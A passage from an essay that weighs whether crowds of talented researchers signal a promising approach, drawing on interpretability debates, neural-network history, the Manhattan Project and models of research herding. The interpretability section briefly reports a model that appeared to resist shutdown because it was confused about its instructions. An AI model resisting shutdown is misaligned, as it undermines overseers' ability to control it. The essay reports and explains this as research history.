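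### Talent without returns?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that companies and institutes have spent talent and millions of dollars on interpretability for returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They doubt that anyone can reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose parameters fill terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They suspect that the field attracts mathematically inclined people who like neat explanations, much as vortex rings attracted Cambridge mathematicians.

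Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model, but weaker against using its internal activity to answer one question, such as whether a request is harmful. The linear probe that beat the autoencoders used internal activity this way. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a list of methods that disappointed as support, and they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks has helped to develop.

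Nanda's criticism is milder, but it carries more weight because it goes against his own interests. He thinks mechanistic interpretability attracts too many people compared with other kinds of safety research, although he wants more talented people in the field as a whole. He no longer expects it to reveal reliably everything a model is thinking, and now sees a high chance that it will be moderately useful. He described a model that appeared to resist being shut down, where mechanistic interpretability wasn't needed to find the cause. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about its instructions, and the resistance stopped once the team clarified them. Nanda also co-wrote Google DeepMind's negative results, so his criticism and those results should not be counted as separate judgements.

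Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on interpretability a month after Google DeepMind's announcement. He argued that developers need to be able to find problems such as deception inside a model before models become much more powerful, and hoped for something like a medical scan for AI within five to ten years. His company has invested heavily in the field, but the need is real even if current methods cannot meet it.

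Anthropic continued to use sparse autoencoders and related methods after others had grown less enthusiastic about them. Smith and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers found autoencoders slightly better at detecting the misuse of biology, where relevant clues may be spread through a prompt. By July 2026 Anthropic also had a new technique. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

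It is still unclear whether sparse autoencoders will deliver. They have not given researchers a definitive list of the concepts inside a model, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such a list exists, but still expect autoencoders to be useful for investigating strange behaviour and faulty data. Flaws in current autoencoders may also be fixable. Neurons have not clearly replaced them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Amodei puts the arrival of a working scan between 2030 and 2035.

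## Cases that went the other way: neural networks and the Manhattan Project

The neural networks that interpretability researchers now struggle to explain come from an approach that most able computer scientists avoided for decades. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes two paradigms for building intelligent machines. The one inspired by logic, which includes expert systems, uses symbols and hand-designed rules of inference, and it was favoured for most of the period from 1970 to 2000. The other is inspired by the brain and learns by adjusting the connections in a network of simple units.

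### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. It has a set of detectors, each of which responds to a pattern among certain points of a picture. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns the weights from examples.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked what such a machine could compute with the best possible weights. A small example shows the kind of limit they found. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. With weights a and b and a threshold t, it needs

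both inputs 0: 0 ≤ t

only the first input 1: a > t

only the second input 1: b > t

both inputs 1: a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b exceeds t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results. To tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black points, a perceptron needs at least one detector that looks at every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors that look at more points as the picture grows, without limit. These requirements defeated the perceptron's purpose, which was to combine many small, local observations.

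The theorems apply only to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the example above. One unit fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and a third subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert suspected that machines with more layers would be equally unproductive, but they presented this as an intuition and left the question open for research. In practice, researchers had no established way to train the extra layers.

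Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) says that the controversy closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened about twenty years later. In a later paper, Olazaran argues that researchers interpreted the debate in different ways, but that the "official" reading, in which neural networks had failed and had to be abandoned, helped to legitimise the rival symbolic approach. This argument is persuasive, because the theorems at issue do not justify giving up on networks with several layers. But he also holds that technical superiority results from the closure of a controversy and so cannot explain it. Later events fit this claim poorly, because when sceptical researchers eventually accepted neural networks, they did so within a year or two on the basis of a measured error rate.

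### The revival of the 1980s

Neural networks were in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work on them in Edinburgh in 1972, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. The article also mentions a paper that used coded language to avoid the taboo. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, remembers him as an exuberant advocate of a maverick programme. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Wright doubts that even Hinton saw its full implications then.

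In the mid-1980s several groups showed that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer. The method calculates how much each weight contributes to the final error. If a signal of 1 passes through two connections with weights of 2 and 3, the output is 6. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Backpropagation finds such effects for every weight by multiplying backwards through the network from the output. Paul Werbos had described the idea in a 1974 thesis, but few people were working on neural networks then, and it had little influence.

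Many researchers then joined the field, and Rappa and Debackere's survey drew on 720 of them in 1990. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton admit in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that backpropagation did not meet its advocates' very high expectations. Networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results, were very hard to train.

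Part of the difficulty is easy to calculate. One common type of artificial neuron passes on at most a quarter of any small change in its input. If the connections neither strengthen nor weaken the signal, the most that can get through eight such layers is

(1/4)⁸ = 1/65,536

The weights in the early layers then have almost no effect on the output, so training hardly changes them. Many researchers concluded that nobody could train a deep network from random starting weights.

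### The thin years

By about 2000, most researchers had left neural networks. Philippe Beaudoin, a software engineer, told The Logic that he was one of about a dozen people at a talk on the subject around that time. Ilya Sutskever, later a founder of OpenAI, told Toronto Life that Hinton's laboratory had ten or so students in the early 2000s, when jobs and funding were scarce. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, said in an interview quoted by Deep Dojo that he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks. They feared that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject, which happened quite often.

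Hinton's early career is weaker evidence of neglect. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes his trouble finding an academic home and reports that he was at four institutions between 1976 and 1986. But young academics often move, and both Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto hired him.

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start the programme Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They made their case in Vancouver at a meeting of about 15 people. CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years, roughly a fortieth of what Japan's Fifth Generation project had cost. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) describes an invitation-only group that included biologists, physicists and psychologists as well as computer scientists. The programme's first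 summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). The University of Toronto reports that Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had studied neural networks since the 1980s, also met informally each year to discuss unpublished ideas.

Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programmes to support, was a physician, not a computer scientist. He noticed that the others at the meeting fell quiet and listened whenever Hinton spoke. He also liked the group's ambition and its members' willingness to risk their standing with colleagues. Silverman treated talent and commitment as signs of promise, and in this case he was right. But he told the story twelve years later, when the group's success was well known. Officials who had backed unsuccessful groups for the same reasons would have been less likely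 to tell their stories.

Some accounts exaggerate how long the neglect lasted. Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, objects that neural networks were already winning contests by 2011. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton says that two of his students showed in 2009 that a neural network could do one part of speech recognition slightly better than methods that others had refined for years. Google had the technique in a product by 2012. An attentive observer therefore had some warning before the result that changed most people's minds.

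### ImageNet

That result depended on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in 2007. It eventually contained more than 15 million images that people had labelled by hand. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Colleagues doubted that the learning methods of the day would benefit from so many pictures.

An annual contest used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program could suggest five labels for each test image, and it made an error if none of them was correct. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers.

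| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Winning entry, an average of seven networks | 15.3% |
| Second-best team | 26.2% |

The winning entry made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up. Two of its seven networks had also been trained on the larger ImageNet collection, but even a single network trained only on the contest's own images would have won easily.

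At about the same time, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. One sceptic had told Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world images would convince them, and ImageNet provided a test on such images.

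Some researchers asked whether other groups could reproduce the result, and whether it would extend to harder tasks such as locating objects within a scene. They tested both, and within a year or two the answer to each question was clearly yes. Most of the field switched to neural networks, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three. The leading AI systems of 2026, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks.

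### Data, computers and a fair judgement

Krizhevsky and colleagues explain the long delay mainly by a shortage of labelled data and computing power. Earlier collections typically held tens of thousands of labelled images, too few to train a network of this size. Training it took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips originally made for video games. If computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, the rate in the earlier example of Lisp machines, a similar setup would have needed

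in 1986: 6 days × 165,000 ≈ 2,700 years

in 2000: 6 days × 256 ≈ 4 years

in 2006: 6 days × 16 ≈ 3 months

Real progress was less regular, and a rich laboratory could have used more machines. Still, the experiment was hopeless in 1986 and probably possible, though expensive, by the mid-2000s. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that engineers could have built special hardware decades earlier, but that a network needs many circuits working at once and silicon was too expensive.

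Better methods helped too. The 2012 network used neurons that output zero for negative input and passed positive input on unchanged, so signals no longer shrank at every layer. In one test, a smaller network with these neurons learned six times as fast as one with an older type. During training, the team also switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers, which stopped the network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of them.

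Most researchers who avoided neural networks in the 1970s had sound reasons, since they lacked a training method, fast computers and large collections of examples. The choice was closer in the 1990s, but Hinton has acknowledged, in remarks that Deep Dojo quotes, that other methods did as well or better. A student who needed publishable results within three years was probably right to choose support vector machines, a rival method that many researchers preferred, even though neural networks eventually succeeded.

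The reviewers are harder to defend. An individual who avoids an approach leaves others free to test it, but a conference that rejects papers because they use neural networks makes it harder for contrary evidence to reach the people who need it. Rejecting them was a mistake by the late 2000s, when suitable computers and data were becoming available. The field also invested too little in an approach with a small chance of a very large return. CIFAR kept the research going for a modest $1 million a year.

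Hinton's group had been right about the general approach for decades without knowing exactly what would make it work. In the 2000s the pioneers worked hard on unsupervised methods, which learn from unlabelled data, but the network that won in 2012 learned entirely from labelled images. Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

### The change of course at Los Alamos

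The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, brought many of the best physicists of the time to a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It was productive in that it reached its goal. The two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Japan in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people.

Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had able people working on two bomb designs, the gun and implosion. The gun seemed simple and practical, so, according to the Department of Energy, William "Deke" Parsons, who directed the work on weapon hardware, gave implosion a low priority, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer carried out early tests of it in relative obscurity. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued for implosion. His case excited Oppenheimer, who put George Kistiakowsky, Parsons's deputy, in charge of improving the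 design. Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along, so Kistiakowsky also became the link between the weapon engineers and the implosion scientists.

The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from nuclear reactors might contain an impurity that would make the gun design fail. In the summer of 1944, measurements of plutonium from an experimental reactor in Tennessee confirmed that it did. On 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun, although implosion still seemed unlikely to work.

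Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory the same month. Robert Bacher took over a division to develop the implosion bomb, and Kistiakowsky led another for its explosive components. Hans Bethe continued to lead theory, and Parsons concentrated on the bomb's overall construction and delivery. On 7 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave the army's chief of staff a new timetable. He promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and said implosion weapons could be delivered that spring if experiments were satisfactory.

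Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likewise says Oppenheimer aimed to put the laboratory's full effort into mastering implosion. The laboratory approved an implosion design in March 1945. Atomic Archive adds that Oppenheimer then appointed a committee of three, including Bacher and Kistiakowsky, to keep the work moving, and put Kenneth Bainbridge in charge of a test scheduled for 4 July. It took place on 16 July, one day short of a year after the decision to abandon the plutonium gun.

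### Why the laboratory could change quickly

Everyone involved agreed that the gun design would fail if the plutonium contained too much of the impurity, and the measurements settled whether it did. Experiments in the 1880s could not test the vortex atom as decisively, because its supporters could always change the shape of the vortex. The plutonium result also came early, from small samples, before the main factory at Hanford, Washington, had produced enough plutonium for a bomb.

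Implosion already had a leader, a staff and some experimental results. Without them, Oppenheimer would have had to start a new programme in July 1944 with less than a year left in his original schedule. The laboratory was partly lucky, because its weapon engineers had given low priority to the method it eventually needed, and it might have had even less to build on if von Neumann had not visited. The concentration of talent did not ensure that people ranked the two methods correctly at the start, but it gave the laboratory strong people to reassign when the ranking changed.

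The people working on the plutonium gun did not depend on it for their careers. Work on the uranium gun continued, which kept much of the earlier work useful and left Parsons with an important job. Oppenheimer could reassign people at once, whereas university physicists have to change subjects on their own. The project also had a clear goal and a deadline, and the government would pay for more than one method at a time.

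Secrecy did not prevent the change because the people who understood the measurements could reach decision-makers, whereas some critics of Livermore's X-ray laser could not.

The scientists' ability helped make the bomb work, but their presence at Los Alamos was not strong independent evidence that it would. Many came because of the war and the fear of a German bomb, so they might have joined even if they thought success unlikely.

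### Crowded and neglected approaches

Neural networks attracted many researchers in the late 1980s, lost most of them in the 1990s and attracted far more after 2012. The first group chose an approach that eventually succeeded, but most of its members left long before then. The table below omits this group because it does not fit neatly into any cell. It also omits string theory and sparse autoencoders because their outcomes are still in dispute.

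The genetic code is listed as neglected because Marshall Nirenberg, who deciphered its first codon, was an outsider whom most of the leading theorists ignored. Cyc, which had little support from other AI researchers, is the only neglected approach in the table that failed. This is not evidence that neglected approaches usually succeed, because most of those that failed probably left no record.

| | Productive | Unproductive by its proponents' main goals |
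|---|---|---|
| Crowded | The Manhattan Project; neural networks after 2012 | The vortex atom; the S-matrix bootstrap; the nuclear-pumped X-ray laser; expert systems as a route to general intelligence; the Fifth Generation project |
| Neglected | Neural networks in the 1970s and around 2000; implosion at Los Alamos before late 1943; Nirenberg's experiments on the genetic code | Cyc |

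## What models and data say about crowding in research

Many researchers joined these crowds by following others. Students took up their supervisors' approaches, and governments started computing programmes because Japan had one. Following others can lead a whole group to the wrong choice even if every member reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this happens in a simple model.

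### A thousand followers

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to join a new approach, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint, such as the result of a quick calculation, that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first researcher follows her hint. If she joins, the second knows her hint was favourable. He joins too if his own hint is favourable, and tosses a coin if it is unfavourable, because the two hints then cancel out.

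If the first two researchers both join, the third should join even if her own hint is unfavourable. The first hint was certainly favourable and the second probably was, so together they outweigh hers. Because she would join either way, her choice reveals nothing about her hint. The fourth researcher is therefore in the same position and also joins, as does everyone after him. If the first two make opposite choices, their hints must have been opposite, and the third researcher follows her own hint, as the first did.

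If the approach is good, the chances after two researchers are

both join: 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595

both stay away: 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

they make opposite choices: 0.21

Opposite choices only restart the process, so the share of herds that settle on the right choice is

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 75.3%

About a quarter of herds therefore settle on the wrong choice. Herds also form quickly, with only about a 1 in 2,400 chance that ten researchers have not yet started one.

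An outside observer learns very little from the size of the herd. The likelihood ratio for a good approach is

one researcher joins: 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3

a thousand join, one after another: 0.753 / 0.247 = 3.05

The last 998 choices add no information to the first two. If all thousand had relied on their own hints, about 700 would have chosen correctly, so the majority would almost certainly have been right.

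An eminent leader can make the herd more likely to be wrong. If the first researcher's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second should always defer to her. The herd then depends on one hint instead of two and is right only 71% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, so that the junior ones could not copy their elders.

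A stubborn researcher can help for the same reason. If the second researcher overrates his own hint and always follows it, the first pair of choices no longer involves a coin toss, and the share of correct herds rises from 75% to 81%. He gains nothing, but his choice gives later researchers clearer evidence.

### Hints, results and shared training

Scientists usually see more than one another's choices, because they read papers, hear arguments and can sometimes repeat a calculation. In the model, if everyone could see all the earlier hints, later researchers would almost always choose correctly. A physicist who joined string theory in 1984 after checking that the anomalies cancelled added some evidence of his own, whereas one who joined only because Edward Witten had done so added almost none. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every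 major theory. They expect a theory's adoption to depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters.

Experimental results can also correct a herd that has settled on the wrong choice. When private hints are right 75% of the time and there are no public results, 81% of herds settle on the right choice. The figure rises to 86% if, on average, one public result as reliable as a private hint appears for every thousand researchers, and to 98% if ten do. This is a reason to trust crowds more in fields with frequent empirical feedback, and it suggests that even a little feedback helps considerably.

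However, researchers get results only from approaches that somebody tries. In one version of the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, everyone can see how well each option has paid off. If good, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. If early hints and results favour the first, everyone may stay with it and never discover that the second is better. Computer scientists in the 1970s could see that symbolic programs worked on some problems, but they could not learn from this what a large neural network would do with millions of examples.

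Real researchers can also divide their time, although this does not always help. Suppose the penalty for an error is the square of its size, and a researcher with a 70% hint can give a new approach all of her time or none. If she follows the hint, her expected loss is 0.3 × 1² = 0.3. If she can also give it half her time, her loss is certain to be 0.5² = 0.25, so she chooses half whatever her hint says. Everyone else then does the same, and nobody learns anything. With five levels of effort to choose from, the typical error eventually falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

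The model's assumption that the hints are independent is too optimistic. Most vortex theorists had the same Cambridge training, and many younger S-matrix theorists had the same few teachers. If their early judgements shared a mistake, even a full exchange of views would not have removed it.

Herds also grow for career reasons, such as the jobs and funding that popular topics attract. A pure cascade, by contrast, is fragile, because a single public result slightly weaker than one private hint can be enough to make people think for themselves again. The 2012 ImageNet result was large enough to change careful people's minds whether or not they were in a cascade, so the rapid switch to neural networks that followed doesn't show that a cascade broke.

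### How a community should divide its effort

Philosophers of science have asked whether everyone should work on the most promising approach, even if they all agree which one it is. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon one day, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, nobody works on Lavoisier's theory before noon, although it has nearly an even chance of being right, and then they all switch at once.

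A small invented example shows what such a community loses. Ten researchers want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can work. They all agree that it is A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. Anyone on the right approach has a 40% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. With *a* people on A and *b* people on B,

chance of a solution = 0.7 × (1 − 0.6ᵃ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6ᵇ)

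| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 6 | 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 5 | 92% |

The best division of ten researchers puts four on an approach that all ten expect to fail. If all ten worked on the favored approach, the tenth would add almost nothing, because the other nine would very probably find the solution if it works at all.

Kitcher argued that ambition can produce a useful division of labour that pure devotion to the truth would not. In the example, suppose all the credit goes to whoever solves the problem first. With ten people on A, each has about a 7% chance of winning the credit. Someone who moves to B alone has a 12% chance, so one person moves. A second also gains by moving, but a third would not. The community ends up with eight people on A and two on B, which is much better than all ten on A but still short of the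 best division.

Science roughly follows a priority rule, under which the first discoverer takes the credit, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defended this rule as a way of spreading effort efficiently among research programmes. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be repeated. If the second team gets little credit, few people will check the first team's result, and a community with a good division of labour may still build on errors. This also matters for judging talent, because an unchecked success attracts people just as a real one does.

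Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who test the theory they think is better and share their results with colleagues. If everyone sees every result immediately, a run of misleading results can persuade the whole community to drop the better theory, and then nobody collects the evidence that would revive it. Zollman's example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large American study found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers lost interest until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that the theory was right.

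In Zollman's models, communities with fewer links between members took longer to reach an answer but were right more often. Giving scientists strong initial opinions had a similar effect. According to Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, which quotes his 2010 paper, combining the two makes disagreement last too long and works worse than either alone. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that the benefit of fewer links depends heavily on the numbers put into the model and appears mainly when the theories are hard to tell apart. Zollman's result therefore shows a possible danger of close communication but doesn't justify restricting it everywhere.

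These models make headcounts harder to interpret. In the invented example, an observer who finds 40% of a field working on B might conclude that opinion is almost evenly divided, when everyone prefers A. The same applies to very able people, because a well-run community should have some of its best people working on approaches that will probably fail. George Kistiakowsky's presence on the implosion bomb in early 1944 showed that Robert Oppenheimer wanted the work to continue, but not that he expected it to succeed.

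### Large fields and dead stars

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for effects of crowding in about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of that year's citations, compared with 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields also became less likely ever to join the most-cited group. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on work that everyone knows.

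Chu and Evans concede in their supplement that they could not separate the size of a field from its age. A young field may try many ideas, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it, in which case growth and a fixed list of classics would both be signs of success. Citations are also a poor measure of progress, since people may cite an old paper out of habit while using new methods. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, a 2021 blog post, calls Chu and Evans's hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, which both spread fast through large fields.

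If crowds of experts can keep new ideas out, a field should change when its leader dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined fields whose leading life scientists had died prematurely. The timing of an early death has little to do with how promising a field is, so this comes closer to an experiment than most studies of science. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the affected fields, while people who had never worked with them published more. The 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues, which covered 452 deaths, put the average increase among outsiders at 8.6%. The newcomers drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

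Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a star who is still alive. A field may therefore lack critics because of its leader's standing more than the strength of the approach. Kelvin's prestige may likewise have kept other physicists away from the vortex atom at first. But 8.6% is a modest change, and the study does not show that the stars' own approaches were wrong, since a field can benefit from new people even if its old ideas were sound.

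### Independent agreement

A better test of whether a crowd is right compares its claims with later evidence. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked about 51,000 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene. They compared these claims with the results of a large programme of automated experiments that had measured the effects of many drugs on cells in a standard way.

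Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than expected by chance, and claims from several papers held up 45% more often, though the plausible range for the second figure is 22% to 74%. Agreement between papers was therefore some evidence for a claim. Among about 2,500 claims with more than one published finding, those whose papers shared authors and used similar methods were less likely to hold up than those studied by separate teams using different methods.

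Danchev and colleagues recommend more decentralised research, but the comparison does not prove that this would help. Outside laboratories may prefer to study strong effects that are easy to reproduce, and such claims would hold up better whoever studied them. The automated experiments can also miss real effects that occur only in certain kinds of cell. The cause matters less to an observer, because agreement between separate teams is a better sign that a claim will hold up in either case.

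*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) describes the same problem as a trade-off. To make progress, scientists need to understand and trust one another's research, and they come to do so by sharing data, methods and collaborators. But the more they depend on one another, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A close community such as Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley might therefore develop an approach very well but have trouble judging whether it is right.

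### Bubbles in biomedicine

Abraham Loeb had no data for his model of theory bubbles, but James Evans and three colleagues have since looked for bubbles in biomedical research. Their paper, *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025), follows 28,504 subfields, with nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations. It examines whether a subfield's popularity lasts longer when it comes from distant researchers rather than a close circle.

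One study placed every paper on two maps, one based on subject headings and the other on who had worked with whom. It measured how widely a subfield's ideas had spread by the distance on these maps between the subfield's papers and the papers that cited them. A subfield counted as collapsed if its citations dropped unusually sharply over two years and then stayed low. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, had collapsed by the end of 2019.

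Two papers illustrate the difference. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells, which might repair it after a heart attack. The paper received 55% of its 887 citations within five years, and few people outside the original circle ever read it. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's work, and Harvard later recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of false data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its 2,469 citations in its first five years, but it gradually reached distant groups. That research led to new cancer treatments and a Nobel Prize.

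More generally, twenty years after they began, 90.9% of the subfields whose ideas had spread most widely among different groups of people had avoided a collapse, compared with 77.5% of those whose ideas had spread least. Limited spread is a useful warning sign, but most subfields that showed it still avoided a collapse.

Subfields in which elite scientists wrote a larger share of the papers were more likely to collapse. Kang and colleagues suggest that other researchers overrate the early findings of famous scientists, try to extend them, and fail. If the same pattern held for whole approaches, a heavy concentration of elite scientists could be evidence against an approach (a likelihood ratio below 1).

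There are two reasons not to go that far. The team built every subfield around a paper by an elite scientist, so the data include no subfields that such scientists ignored from the start. Citations can also fall because a field has succeeded. Work on cracking the genetic code would have looked like a collapse after 1966, because the code had been deciphered. Kang and colleagues show that the collapsed subfields had contributed less to clinical research, so many of them probably declined for reasons other than success. This only partly answers the second point, because basic research can succeed without reaching a clinic.

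Funders were slow to withdraw from collapsed subfields. Papers in more than 80% of them acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six. People who had published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed wrote fewer papers over the next ten years than people who had entered earlier. Latecomers to a fashionable subject therefore seem to suffer much of the harm, although they may also have been less productive to begin with.

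*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) looks for the cause of crowding in how researchers get credit. Citations should in principle reward work that is valuable to society, but they may attract too many people to established fields, where there are more colleagues to cite a paper.

### The cost of leaving and the pull of AI

A crowd can also outlast the reasons it formed, because changing direction can set researchers back. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured how far each new paper or patent was from its authors' earlier work. According to Nature Asia, they covered 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the harder they found it to publish, the fewer citations they received and the less likely their work was to be among the 5% most cited. Papers on COVID-19 received more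 attention than usual, but researchers whose earlier work was furthest from the subject still did worse than those whose work was close to it.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praises the data but thinks the study neglects the benefits of moving to new topics and other explanations, such as delayed rewards. A researcher may have to write a poor first paper in a new subject before writing ten good ones. Researchers may also move because their earlier work was going badly. Still, the pivot penalty may help explain why, as Kyle Myers found, it takes a lot of funding to draw scientists towards new topics.

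AI tools may be adding to the crowding. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences and medicine. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports their finding that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not and receive nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrinks by 4.63% with AI use, and scientists engage with one another's work 22% less.

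Ambitious scientists at well-equipped laboratories probably took up AI first, so the tools may not explain the whole difference in output. The narrowing of topics is also fairly small. If it is real, though, it resembles the problem in Kitcher's model, since each scientist gains by going where the tools work best, which leaves the community with fewer people working on other topics.

At least one AI tool has had the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study by supplying information about them. A tool that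 needs plenty of existing data gives researchers a reason to keep working on topics that already have it.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures the likelihood ratio directly. Danchev and colleagues come close to measuring one part of it by comparing what scientists agreed on with what later experiments found, but they studied single claims and did not assess how able the scientists were. Kang and colleagues did record where elite scientists worked, but they measured lasting attention instead of success. The studies of large fields, early deaths, changes of subject and AI tools mainly concern how productive researchers are and how freely they move. They help explain why a crowd may be poor evidence, but they don't measure how poor it is.

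A direct measurement would need a list of approaches drawn up before anyone knew how they would end, and somebody to return years later to see how they had turned out. The sample would not have to be enormous. Suppose that the 100 invented approaches from the beginning were real, with talent around 12 of the 20 productive ones and 24 of the 80 unproductive ones. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm would be

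√(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/24 − 1/80) = 0.25

This gives a 95% range of about 1.2 to 3.3 around the true value of 2. A hundred fairly chosen histories would probably be enough to show that talent is a favourable sign, but not whether it is a strong one. Old grant applications might provide such a sample, since applicants state their goals in advance and funders keep records of the proposals they reject.
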